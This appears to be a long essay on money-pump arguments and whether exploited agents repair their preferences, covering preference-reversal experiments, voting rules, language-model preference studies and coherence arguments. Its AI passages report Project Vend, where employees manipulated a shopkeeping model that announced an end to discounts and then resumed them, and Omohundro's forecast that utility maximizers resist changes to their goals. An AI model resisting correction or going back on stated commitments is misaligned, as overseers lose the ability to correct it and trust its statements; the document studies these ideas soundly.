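Omohundro predicted that an agent that discovers it can be exploited will change its preferences. Experimenters have come close to testing this on people by running money pumps on them for real money. Companies and parliaments have long used voting procedures that can produce cycles. In each case, the exploited party could change its preferences, change the rule it acts on, or do nothing.

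### Pumping people in the laboratory

The experiments rely on preference reversal, a pattern that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. They showed people pairs of bets such as this one:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 35/36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose a safer bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose one of them prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy the safer bet back for $3. She again has no bet, but is $2 poorer.

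Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, ran this pump on subjects without warning them. As Braga (2003) describes the design in *Preference Reversal*, each subject chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve bets, knowing only that the experimenter might carry out any trade that fitted the answers. The experimenter then ran the pump once for each pair on which the subject had reversed, and repeated the whole procedure. Other subjects went through both runs without the pump. The size of a reversal is the gap between the prices of the two bets, which is the amount the subject loses each time the pump runs.

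| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average size, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| With the pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reviewers have read these results differently. Braga sees a large drop in the number of reversals among the exploited subjects. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, report that the pump reduced the cost of each reversal by 39% but did not make reversals less frequent. Both readings fit the table, because the exploited group started with more reversals than the other group and ended with about the same number. Averaged over the two runs, its reversals cost $2.52 each, against $4.10 in the other group, which is probably where the 39% comes from.

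Multiplying the averages gives a loss of roughly $8 per exploited subject in the first run and $3 in the second. The other subjects would have lost about $9 and then $6, so practice alone explains part of the improvement. The second run also included the pump, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered once nobody could exploit them.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made the money pump easier to notice. Their subjects saw one pair at a time and knew they would have to make any trade that fitted their answers. A subject who reversed, meaning that her prices contradicted her choice, went through the pump and then answered again about the same pair until her prices matched her choice. Of the 83 subjects Braga describes, 29 reversed on the first pair, and they stopped reversing after an average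 of 1.7 rounds of the pump.

| Pair | Reversals among people not yet exploited | Reversals among people already exploited |
|---|---|---|
| First | 29 of 83 (35%) | |
| Second | 11 of 54 (20%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Third | 6 of 43 (14%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The third pair gives the best evidence that the lesson lasted, at least until the end of the session. The 43 people in the middle column had already answered consistently twice, so one would expect them to be more consistent than the people who had lost money, but they reversed more often.

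Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether the effect carries over to choices where nobody is exploiting the subject. According to Arkes and colleagues, the reversal rate in their experiment started at 33%, halved after three rounds of the pump and fell below 5% after the ninth. The subjects also became more consistent in a separate setting without a market, even when the choices were hypothetical or involved environmental lotteries. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped making reversals after three rounds.

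### Repaired preferences or consistent answers

Chu and Chu's exploited subjects stopped losing money within a few rounds, but they may not have repaired their preferences. As Braga points out, they had no chance of ever playing the bets, so what they thought of the bets didn't matter. A subject could stop losing money just by writing the higher price next to the bet she had chosen, even if she felt the same as before about long shots.

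There may also have been no cyclic preference to repair. Braga describes a 1990 study in which Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman looked for the source of the inconsistency, mostly using imaginary payoffs. They took cases where someone had chosen the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, and where a guaranteed sum of money lay between her two prices. They then looked at how she chose between that sum and each bet.

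| Her choices | What they indicate | Share of 620 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot over the sum, and the sum over the safer bet | Cyclic preferences | 10.0% |
| The sum over both bets | Too high a price for the long shot | 65.5% |
| Both bets over the sum | Too low a price for the safer bet | 6.1% |
| Safer bet over the sum, and the sum over the long shot | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |

Only one case in ten resembles the scholar in the dean's office. In most of the others, the person's choices were consistent, but she had asked too much for the long shot. Cherry and colleagues found that their subjects stopped reversing by lowering their stated values. This suggests that they had changed how they turned preferences into prices, which is a change in their choice rule and not in their preferences. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz use existing data to reach a compatible conclusion,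 that stable preferences plus random error explain the behaviour when the incentives reward truthful answers.

Reversals also become rarer even when nobody exploits them. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people bid to sell each bet in five successive auctions. In one type of auction with real money, 75% of those who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher at first, but only 28% did by the fifth round. However, the opposite mistake rose from 8% to 33% of those who chose the long shot. Braga suspects that bidders were following the last market price, from which they would learn little about their own preferences. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, found that watching the lotteries played before making decisions was enough to make reversals rarer.

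A better test would return to the exploited subjects weeks later, offer them bets they would really play, and give them no reward for consistency. The separate setting in Cherry and colleagues' experiment comes closest. Even there, a subject who had formed a habit of checking her prices against her choices would look the same as one whose preferences had changed.

A more serious limitation for Omohundro's forecast is that the subjects could protect themselves only by giving consistent answers. They had to make every trade that fitted their answers, and they couldn't stop after the first loss, avoid the experimenter or remember what they had given up. Students who were free to put off choosing a headset sometimes did so, and exploited subjects might have done the same. The experiments show that people respond quickly to losses, but not whether they would rather revise their preferences than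 protect themselves in another way.

### Whether incoherent people are worse off

Arkes and colleagues also looked for evidence that people lose anything by being inconsistent. They found 107 articles on money pumps or Dutch books and transitivity, none of which showed a person repeatedly losing money through cyclic choices. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversal, only four measured what people lost through a reversal, and these were the four pump experiments described above. Another 200 publications dealt with people whose preference between two options changes when a third is added, and none demonstrated a loss.

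In 2011 one of the three wrote to about 1,000 researchers, asking for cases where incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The replies named ten studies, and only one of the new ones deserved a closer look. Its participants bet as though two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all, but the money was hypothetical.

In some studies, more consistent people did no better than others, or did worse. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, about the figures behind a screening test for prostate cancer. Arkes and colleagues report that the consistency of a person's estimates was not correlated with their accuracy, and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. They also cite an experiment with more than 800 participants in which people who violated expected utility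 theory and consistency over time earned more, on average, than people who did not.

Arkes and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to measure. They may also have looked, found nothing and failed to publish, which would help the sceptics. A study can only show exploitation if it includes an exploiter, and in the four studies that did, people who reversed their preferences lost money. Arkes and colleagues have mainly shown that such exploiters are rare or hard to find, and an agent that expects to meet few of them has little reason to protect itself.

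The cancer study is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody who argues from money pumps claims that consistent beliefs are accurate. Someone can be entirely consistent while confident in a falsehood. Arkes and colleagues themselves give the example of a person who assigns a 99% probability to the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% to the claim that it does.

They also argue that inconsistency can be useful, citing Houston, McNamara and Steer's model of an animal looking for food in winter. The animal can store up to 40 units of energy and dies if its reserves reach zero. Patches with more food may also have predators. When its reserves are between 15 and 38, the choices that best keep it alive form a cycle, so removing the cycle would make it more likely to die. But the animal is choosing whatever gives it the best chance of survival, so it already maximizes expected utility,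 with survival as the only outcome that counts. Its choices form a cycle only if they are described as choices between patches.

Arkes and colleagues find little evidence that people lose anything by being inconsistent, or that those who do lose keep making the same mistake. If people learn from such losses, that partly supports Omohundro, who expected exploited agents to learn. But if the losses are rare, few people will have the chance to learn from them.

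### Boards and parliaments

Bales offers company boards and democracies as evidence that well-designed institutions can remain exploitable. Many boards decide by majority vote, and majority preferences can form a cycle, like those of the three-member committee that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Companies keep the procedure despite fierce competition. Bales infers that the weakness does them little harm or that the benefits of majority voting outweigh it, though he calls the examples only suggestive.

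A supplier who charged the committee $20 for each change of contract could take it through the whole cycle only if the committee kept reopening the question. Many assemblies restrict reopening. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual of procedure, members normally can't bring back a defeated motion in the same session unless somebody who voted with the winning side moves to reconsider it. Committees with three options also often vote on two, put the winner against the third, and then stop. Both practices resemble the item rule, under which an agent never takes back something it has given up.

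The committee's votes would then go as follows:

| First vote | Winner | Next opponent | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | C | C |
| B or C | B | A | A |
| A or C | C | B | B |

The supplier can no longer keep collecting fees by taking voters through the same cycle of choices. But the chair can get any result by setting the order of the votes, so an exploiter might gain by bribing them.

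Assemblies have also faced the item rule's other weakness, which is that someone can relabel an old option as a new one. In March 2019 John Bercow, the Speaker of the House of Commons, ruled that the British government could not ask members to vote again on substantially the same Brexit deal they had already rejected. Later that month the government brought back only part of the deal, and he allowed the vote.

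These rules weaken Bales's example in one respect, because a board that limits the reopening of votes has some protection against exploitation. The example still counts against Omohundro's fourth premise, that the way to remove the weakness is to become an expected-utility maximizer, since the members keep their preferences and the majority vote. But it is little evidence of what exploitation leads to, because assemblies may have adopted such rules to save time, without ever having met a supplier of this kind.

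Cycles may also be uncommon in practice. If a board disagrees only about how much to spend, and each member likes an amount less the further it is from her favourite, majority votes can't form a cycle. Even a board with no protection against exploitation may then lose little.

Bales has in mind that each new government in a democracy can reverse what the last one did. British governments nationalized the steel industry in 1951, began to sell it off in 1953, nationalized most of it again in 1967 and privatized it in 1988. Each change had legal and administrative costs, which the country had to pay whether or not anyone was exploiting it. Democracies limit such reversals with constitutions that are hard to amend and contracts that are expensive to cancel. They could prevent more reversals by fixing one set of preferences permanently, but elections would then have little purpose.

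### Language models

Language models will answer thousands of questions about what they prefer, so researchers can measure their consistency directly. Mazeika and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes described in text, and fitted a utility function to the answers. The fit was better for more capable models. These models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. For the largest models, cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

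This seems to support the later version of Omohundro's argument, in which it doesn't matter whether a system repairs itself or its makers repair it beforehand. However, nobody had exploited these models, and they had not inspected and revised themselves, so the result isn't evidence about what would make a system change. The test is also poorly suited to finding preferential gaps, because a model that has to pick one of two outcomes will pick one even if it has no preference.

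Models' answers may also depend on how researchers ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the cultural values models express vary greatly with presentation format. An exploiter could use this by changing the wording between offers, even if the model's choices never formed a cycle under any one wording.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with real money at stake. Employees talked the model into handing out discount codes and giving away some of its stock, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The employees used persuasion, not a money pump that exploits a cycle or gap in preferences, and an expected-utility maximizer that believed what they said could have made the same losses.

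The model's reaction still shows that an agent can recognize a weakness and plan to remove it without following through. An employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The developers made the lasting changes. In the second phase of the trial, they gave the shopkeeper better tools for tracking its stock and costs, and required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. They also appointed another AI agent as its manager, but this helped less because the manager approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. The shop's results improved, and Anthropic credited the procedures with much of the improvement. But the developers had also switched to newer models, so the trial doesn't show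 how much of the improvement came from the procedures and how much from a more capable shopkeeper.

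## What patches cost compared with adopting a utility function

Checking prices and delivery times helped Anthropic's shopkeeper, but it also added work to every order. Every protection has costs of this kind, and adopting a utility function has some of its own. An agent can compare its options by estimating the same five costs for each:

- Residual loss is what exploiters still take.
- Good trades forgone are the honest offers the agent turns down.
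- Running costs cover memory, computation and checks.
- One-off costs cover setting up the protection.
- Preference loss is how much worse things go, by the agent's present preferences, because it has changed them.

| Option | Residual loss | Good trades forgone | Running cost | One-off cost | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Up to everything it owns | None | None | None | None |
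| Refuse every trade | Fees for keeping what it has | All | None | None | None |
| Comparison rule | A payment or so per exploiter | Those that old refusals rule out | Remembering and comparing offers | Small | None |
| Looking ahead | Repeated offers, Upfront pump | Some free information | Working through the tree | Small | None |
| Keeping to a plan | Offers it did not foresee | Good offers outside the plan | Planning and self-control | Any commitment device | None, if its preferences stay the same |
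| Screening traders | Exploiters who pass | Honest traders who fail | Checks | Building the screen | None |
| Utility function | None from ordinary money pumps | None | Estimating probabilities and utilities | Changing its preferences | At least one ranking, if they were cyclic |

The table leaves out fraud and threats, which work against every option. A patch can also make an agent refuse something it wants, which counts as a good trade forgone.

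### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, an agent receives 1,000 offers a year, 2% of them from exploiters. Each exploiter would take $600 from an agent with no rule, and each honest trade gains the agent $5. The comparison rule forbids taking anything worse than what the agent has turned down. Under this rule, each exploiter takes only $20, but the agent misses 5% of the honest trades.

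| | 980 honest offers | 20 exploiters | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $4,900 | −$12,000 | −$7,100 |
| Refuse every trade | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Comparison rule | $4,655 | −$400 | $4,255, less the cost of memory |
| Utility function | $4,900 | $0 | $4,900, less the cost of repair |

The comparison rule improves the agent's position by $11,355 a year, before the cost of memory. A utility function could add at most another $645 a year plus the cost of memory, so adopting one is better only if it costs less than that total per year. A one-off cost is spread over the years the agent will benefit. If memory is free and adopting a utility function costs $3,000 once, it overtakes the rule after about four years and eight months.

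The result depends heavily on how common exploiters are. The next table assumes that memory is free. Its last column gives the yearly cost below which repair beats every other option in the example.

| Share of exploiters | No rule | Comparison rule | Utility function, before costs | Repair must cost less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5,000 | $4,750 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 0.1% | $4,395 | $4,725 | $4,995 | $270 |
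| 1% | −$1,050 | $4,502 | $4,950 | $448 |
| 2% | −$7,100 | $4,255 | $4,900 | $645 |
| 5% | −$25,250 | $3,512 | $4,750 | $1,238 |
| 10% | −$55,500 | $2,275 | $4,500 | $2,225 |
| 20% | −$116,000 | −$200 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

If repair costs $1,000 a year, the agent does best with no rule when fewer than about one in 2,300 offers comes from an exploiter. Above that, the comparison rule is best until exploiters make 3.8% of the offers, and then repair is best. Refusing every trade is better than repair only when exploiters make more than 80% of the offers.

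A second patch adds much less than the first. Suppose the agent also screens traders, catching 90% of exploiters and refusing 5% of honest traders. Without the comparison rule, the screen would save $10,800 a year and cost $245 in lost trades. With the rule, each exploiter takes only $20, so the screen saves $360 and costs about $233. If exploiters made only 1% of the offers, adding the screen to the rule would lose the agent money.

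### Dropping a preference

One drawback of repair is the computation it requires. Exact expected-utility maximization is intractable for an agent that describes the world in fine detail, though coarser descriptions and approximations reduce the computation needed. Repair also takes effort that, as Bales notes, developers could instead put into making an AI system better at reasoning about finance, which would protect it from traders who know more than it does.

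An agent with cyclic preferences also has to give up something it wants. Suppose the scholar in the dean's office keeps her preferences for A over B and for B over C. Transitivity then requires her to prefer A to C, so she can't just become indifferent between them and has to reverse her preference for C over A.

Bales describes an AI system with such preferences that builds a successor without the cycle. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A. The original system prefers C, so by its standards the successor is paying to make things worse. Bales assumes that the original system cares about outcomes regardless of which agent brings them about. If it didn't care what its successor ended up with, this loss would disappear.

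The scholar could reverse any one of her three preferences. To put a price on each, suppose she chooses by rank when two salaries differ by $700 or less, and by pay when they differ by more. She would then give up as much as $200 in salary to have A rather than B, because the gap would grow from $500 to $700, and the same is true of B over C. She would give up nearly $300 to have C rather than A, because the gap would shrink from $1,000 but stay above $700.

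| Preference she reverses | New order, best first | Swap she will now pay for | What she used to give up to avoid that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | A for B | $200 |
| B over C | C, A, B | B for C | $200 |
| C over A | A, B, C | C for A | $300 |

Reversing either of the first two preferences costs her less per choice than reversing the third, but she should also consider how often she will face each choice. If she expects to choose between A and B ten times in her career and between C and A only once, reversing the first preference costs $2,000 in total and reversing the third costs $300.

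She can't choose a repair using only her rankings of the contracts. If the dean later let her pick freely from all three contracts, the first repair would lead her to B, the second to C and the third to A. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so her preferences among the repairs are also circular, and the dean could charge her $20 each time she changed her mind about which one to make. She could settle the question by adding up dollar amounts, but she would then be using a method that goes beyond her rankings.

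Adopting a utility function would also affect choices that have nothing to do with the dean. One simple utility function puts a fixed price on each step in rank, say $600 from associate to full professor and $300 from assistant to associate. This gives the order C, A, B. She would have to apply the same prices to every later job offer, including those from honest universities.

### Undoing the change

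A scholar who repaired her preferences by adopting a utility function would have no reason to restore the old preference, since by her new standards it was a mistake. She could arrange in advance for someone to restore it after a year, but by then she might pay that person not to. Omohundro predicted that systems with utility functions would protect those functions from modification. A patch is easier to remove because the scholar still has the preferences she would use to judge it.

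An agent that doesn't know how common exploiters are therefore has a reason to try a patch first. Suppose the share of exploiters is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, memory is free, and repair costs $1,000 a year and is permanent. Repairing immediately gives an average of $3,748 a year. If the agent follows the comparison rule for a year while it learns the share, it makes about $247 less in that year. It can then keep the rule if exploiters are rare and repair itself if they are common, which gives an average of $4,113 a year from then on. That is $365 a year more than immediate repair gives, so the agent recovers the first-year loss by the end of the second year.

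A repair can also go wrong. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI system that creates a more capable version of itself faces the same danger humans face when they build AI, because the new version may not share its goals. In one of his examples, a system that makes paper clips copies its goal into a more capable system. If the goal credits each system only for the clips it makes itself, the copy becomes a competitor with a reason to eliminate the original.

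Salib discusses increases in capability, whereas a change of preferences need not produce a stronger rival. But anyone repairing their own preferences has to change some and leave the rest alone, and they may find it hard to notice a mistake. In the worked example, a 1% chance of an error costing $10,000 a year would add $100 to the expected yearly cost of repair.

### Rules that conflict

Patches avoid these risks, but an agent that adopts several of them may find that they conflict. In the single-sweetening tree, where the agent can swap A for B and then B for A+, the strict-preference rule forbids it to give up A. The Caprice Rule forbids it to keep A, because a better version is within reach. An agent that follows both rules therefore has no permitted option at the first choice.

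A resolute plan can conflict with the comparison rule too. If the dean charges for every swap, the scholar may plan to trade A for C and C for B, and then stop. But under the comparison rule, she can't take B once she has given up A. She needs to know in advance which rule takes priority. Five rules make ten pairs to check for conflicts, and ten rules make 45, not counting conflicts that arise only among three or more rules.

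Some patches work well together. Looking ahead makes the scholar pay $20 in the Upfront Money Pump, where the dean offers A−, then B, then C. If she also follows the comparison rule, she knows that she won't be allowed to take B after refusing A−, or C after refusing B. Refusing A− therefore leaves her with A, so she has no reason to pay.

An agent may also have to keep adding rules. Foresight seemed enough until Rabinowicz thought of repeating the offers. Ahmed's self-regulation blocks the Upfront pump, but not Gustafsson's version, in which the scholar draws a contract at random.

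In the worked example, suppose someone invents a new pump every two years, and every exploiter can take $600 again during the month before the agent finds a rule that stops it. Relying on patches then costs about $480 more a year, and the amount worth spending on repair rises from $645 to about $1,130. New pumps are less of a threat to an agent whose preferences have gaps but no cycles, because Petersen's theorem covers every finite tree the agent knows. For cyclic preferences, the only patch discussed so far with a comparable guarantee is refusing to move at all, and the agent still pays any fees for what it holds.

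### Consistency only where it is needed

An agent could instead make its preferences consistent only in situations where someone is likely to exploit them. Bales suggests that an AI system might behave like an expected-utility maximizer in most of its dealings with humans, or only in situations it is likely to meet, and follow no utility function elsewhere. He also mentions Wei Dai's argument that training may produce this consistency only in environments similar to the training environments.

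An agent could save a lot by repairing only some of its preferences. Suppose the agent in the worked example can identify a group of 100 offers, such as those from strangers, that includes all 20 from exploiters. If repairing its preferences for this tenth of its choices costs a tenth as much as a full repair, the cost falls from $1,000 to $100 a year. The agent then makes $4,800, compared with $3,900 after a full repair and $4,255 under the comparison rule.

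The agent saves this money only while exploiters stay where it expects them. If half of them got into the other 900 offers, they would take $6,000. Using the comparison rule for those offers would reduce the loss to $200 but also block some honest trades.

Repairing preferences in only one setting creates a new weakness. Suppose the scholar trains herself to prefer A to C in the dean's office but still prefers C to A everywhere else. The dean sells her A for C and $20 in his office, and a colleague sells her C for A and $20 in the corridor. The cycle now takes two swaps instead of three. Partial repair is safer when goods and offers can't easily move between settings, or when the agent remembers in one setting what it turned down in the other.

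### What a utility function leaves open

An agent that adopts a utility function can still find some bad bargains attractive. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal maximizes expected utility, and his utility is the number of happy days he will live, with no upper limit. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day.

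The mugger first promises to bring back double the money, then 10 times and finally 2,000 times as much. Pascal refuses every time, and explains that he finds larger promises of money less believable. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true and that the mugger will keep his word. For the wallet, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

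(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion days = 100 days.

Pascal gives up one day for an expected 100, so he hands over the wallet. He will almost certainly lose the money, and the mugger can offset any fixed amount of doubt by promising more. This is not a money pump, though, since his preferences are consistent and he might get the reward.

An upper limit on utility would let Pascal keep his wallet. If no outcome could be worth more to him than a trillion happy days, the offer would be worth at most a ten-thousandth of a day. He could also keep his wallet if his doubts grew at least as fast as the promised reward. Bales considers a related offer of infinite value for £100 and replies that the agent should ask whether paying is the best way to pursue such value. It probably isn't, since the person making the offer may be lying. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend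 advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would help him avoid future muggings.

The comparison rule doesn't protect against a mugger either, since an agent with patched preferences can still care about enormous rewards. But if the repair itself introduced a utility with no upper limit, the resulting losses would be a cost of the repair. In the worked example, these losses would exceed $645 a year if each of the 20 exploiters could get just $33 this way.

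Unlimited utility can also lead to a guaranteed loss. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Lin, who values every extra dollar equally, however many she has. She owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg gamble, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the average winnings, and there are infinitely many possible results. Before the first flip, the ticket is therefore worth more to Lin than any sum of money, even though it will pay only a finite sum whatever happens.

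A stranger offers her $100 and an equivalent ticket, based on another coin, in exchange for hers. She pays $50 for a ride to meet him, and when she arrives she learns that his ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than $116, so she refuses the trade. She would have refused whatever his ticket had won, so she was certain to lose the $50.

Looking ahead would keep Lin at home, but Russell and Isaacs have a version that works even on someone who looks ahead. The stranger will come to Lin unless she pays him $50. If he comes, he will tell her what her ticket has won and then offer his unplayed ticket for hers plus $100. She knows she would accept, because she values an unplayed ticket above any prize. But before she learns her prize, she prefers losing $50 and keeping her ticket to losing $100 and getting an equivalent one, so she pays the $50.

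The four axioms don't rule this out, because they guarantee a utility function only for prospects with finitely many outcomes. Lin violates a further principle that Russell and Isaacs defend. Under this principle, if she would prefer one option whatever the answer to some question, she should prefer it before she knows the answer, even when the question has infinitely many possible answers.

### Endless offers

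An infinite series of offers can cause trouble even when no single prize is large. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many pieces and offering them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she makes every decision within an hour. She wants most to stay in the Garden of Eden, and second to eat as much apple as possible. God will expel her only if she takes infinitely many pieces.

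Whichever other pieces Eve takes, taking the next one gets her more apple and doesn't affect whether she is expelled. She therefore takes every piece and loses the Garden. If she could choose all the pieces at once, she could choose a large finite number. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take them all if she has to choose one at a time, can't bind herself and is sure that no choice will influence later ones. They defend the decision rule and blame the result on her inability to bind herself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against excusing a decision rule in this way.

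Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, note that agents in such cases can be money-pumped although their preferences have no obvious defect. This threatens money-pump arguments in general, because if unobjectionable preferences can lead to the same kind of loss as cyclic ones, the loss is weaker evidence that cyclic preferences are irrational.

Gustafsson answers with a series in which an exploiter offers the agent more and more money. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has received, but if it accepts every offer, it must return everything and pay a penalty. Suppose rationality required the agent to accept every offer. At the first offer, it would foresee that accepting leads to the penalty, while refusing leaves it with what it has now. It should therefore refuse, which contradicts the assumption.

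This shows that rationality doesn't require the agent to accept every offer, but it doesn't show where the agent should stop. Gustafsson tentatively suggests refusing the first offer of money. A plan to stop after a million offers would be arbitrary, and the agent would have no reason to keep to it when the millionth offer came. An agent that refuses the first offer misses a certain gain, but it doesn't pay for something it could have kept for free.

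His proof relies on a refusal ending the series, but Eve is still offered the later pieces after she refuses one. If she expects to take all of them, refusing the first won't keep her in the Garden, so she still has a reason to take it. The apple therefore remains a problem for an expected-utility maximizer that can't bind itself. Bales sets infinite series aside when modelling AI systems, and an agent that receives 1,000 offers a year can also ignore them when comparing patches with a utility function.

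## Whether the rules undercut the prediction of self-repair

The protective rules bear mainly on the fourth premise of Omohundro's forecast, that the way for an agent to remove a weakness is to become an expected-utility maximizer. If the scholar keeps contract C because she has already turned down A, the dean's pump stops, even though her preferences are still cyclic.

The first premise, that an agent without a utility function is exploitable, is doubtful even without the rules. Thornley reviewed the theorems usually cited for it and found that none supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms with a utility function but isn't about losses. The complete class theorem rules out strategies that are sometimes worse than an alternative and never better, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. A critic replied with a short proof that an agent that puts a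 price on every swap can be money-pumped if its preferences form a cycle. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it excludes only cycles. An agent can also lack a utility function because it violates Continuity. For example, it might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion. Bales notes that this isn't a guaranteed loss, since the agent gets a lower risk for its penny.

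The agent might notice a weakness by inspecting its own code, or by finding that it has paid for something it already had. It could then change how it acts without changing what it prefers. Similarly, Omohundro suggested in his 2008 talk that a system designed to be averse to changing its own code might build another layer on top and make its changes there. He meant this as a warning that such barriers don't prevent self-improvement, but a system that can do this could also put a choice rule in the upper layer and leave its preferences alone.

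### All possible vulnerabilities

Omohundro could reply that a rule that stops the known pumps isn't enough. In the same talk, he said that a self-improving system would consider "all possible vulnerabilities", not only those that competitors currently exploit.

Bales answers that an AI system gains nothing from being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation. For example, if a system has cyclic preferences about some rare mineral, only someone who can get hold of the mineral can exploit those preferences.

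Both could be right, because considering a weakness usually takes fewer resources than removing it. Omohundro says the agent removes its irrationalities only if this doesn't take too many resources, so it has to compare what a repair would take with the loss it would prevent. Preventing a pump that has a one-in-a-billion chance of costing the agent $1 million is worth only a tenth of a cent. But preventing a billion independent pumps like this one would be worth $1 million, and a single repair might prevent them all.

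This favours repair mainly for agents with cyclic preferences, since agents with preferential gaps can already use Petersen's rule to protect themselves in every finite decision tree they know. Bales adds that an adversary might obtain an AI system's source code, which could make some kinds of exploitation more likely. The adversary could then run copies of the system to search for a series of trades the system would accept. This search would also reveal the system's choice rule, so keeping the rule private would no longer help.

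Omohundro also stressed that a change an agent makes to itself affects its whole future. A system that expects to run for a century has longer to make up the one-off loss from repair, but it bears the yearly loss from its changed preferences for longer. If that yearly loss is greater than the loss from the patch, repair is never worthwhile. Omohundro warned that a system which subtly changed its goals might behave very badly from then on by its current standards. He therefore expected such systems to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves.

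### Whether a patched agent appears coherent

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument concerns how advanced agents will look to humans. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, he turns Omohundro's drive round San Francisco Bay into three $50 taxi rides that take a traveller from Berkeley back to Berkeley. Training, selection or the traveller's own reflection should tend to eliminate such trips, because staying at home is obviously better. Noticing the $150 loss is enough for this to happen, even if nobody recognizes the trips as irrational.

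Yudkowsky doesn't expect agents to be perfectly consistent, which would take too much computation. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, and then how likely it is that both the statement and a certain lemma are true. The lemma may suggest a proof, so the agent may give a higher probability the second time, although two statements can't be more likely together than either is alone. He claims that humans won't be able to predict any specific, large inconsistency in advance, because if they can work it out, so can the agent, and an inconsistency large enough for humans to care about will usually be worth the agent's effort to remove.

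This argument concerns behaviour that wastes resources, so it supports patches as much as repair. The comparison rule, for example, would stop the traveller from paying to return to Berkeley. But a patched agent can still look incoherent. An observer who knows the agents' preferences and rules can predict that the scholar's answer to the same offer will depend on what she has already given up, and that a small raise won't settle the graduate's choice if she has a gap between a hospital job and an orchestra job.

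Yudkowsky leaves room for such cases. He says a predictable inconsistency might survive if it does the agent no damage, meaning that nobody can use it to bring about an outcome "less than maximally preferred by the agent". The graduate meets this condition if she follows Petersen's rule, because she never ends up with a job when she could have had one she prefers. The scholar can't meet it, because she prefers some other contract to whichever one she gets. The condition is too strict to separate good behaviour from bad in her case, and a fairer test would be whether she pays for something she could have kept for free.

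A less informed observer may still do well to treat a patched agent as a utility maximizer. In a comment on *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a forum post about Bales's article, a reader compares such an observer to a poor chess player facing an above-average one. The weaker player may have no better method than expecting high-scoring moves, even though the opponent's thinking is complicated and flawed. The reader concedes that this is somewhat circular, because the observer must already know what counts as a good score.

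A model that predicts the scholar's next trade may mislead the dean about what she would do if someone offered to change her preferences. Omohundro expects a utility maximizer to resist most such changes. The scholar might accept an offer to fill the gap in her preferences or refuse it, and the dean couldn't tell which from her past trades.

### A force toward coherence

Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) claims only that inconsistent agents are under some pressure to change. The pressure can come from the agent itself, from whoever designs or selects it, or from more consistent competitors. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary from AI Impacts, which published her essay, concludes that there is "non-zero pressure" toward coherence, not that advanced AI must be coherent. Omohundro had likewise described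 his drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Grace answers the objection that a utility function can be found for any behaviour, so the coherence arguments predict nothing, by pointing out that an agent's internal state matters too. In her example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

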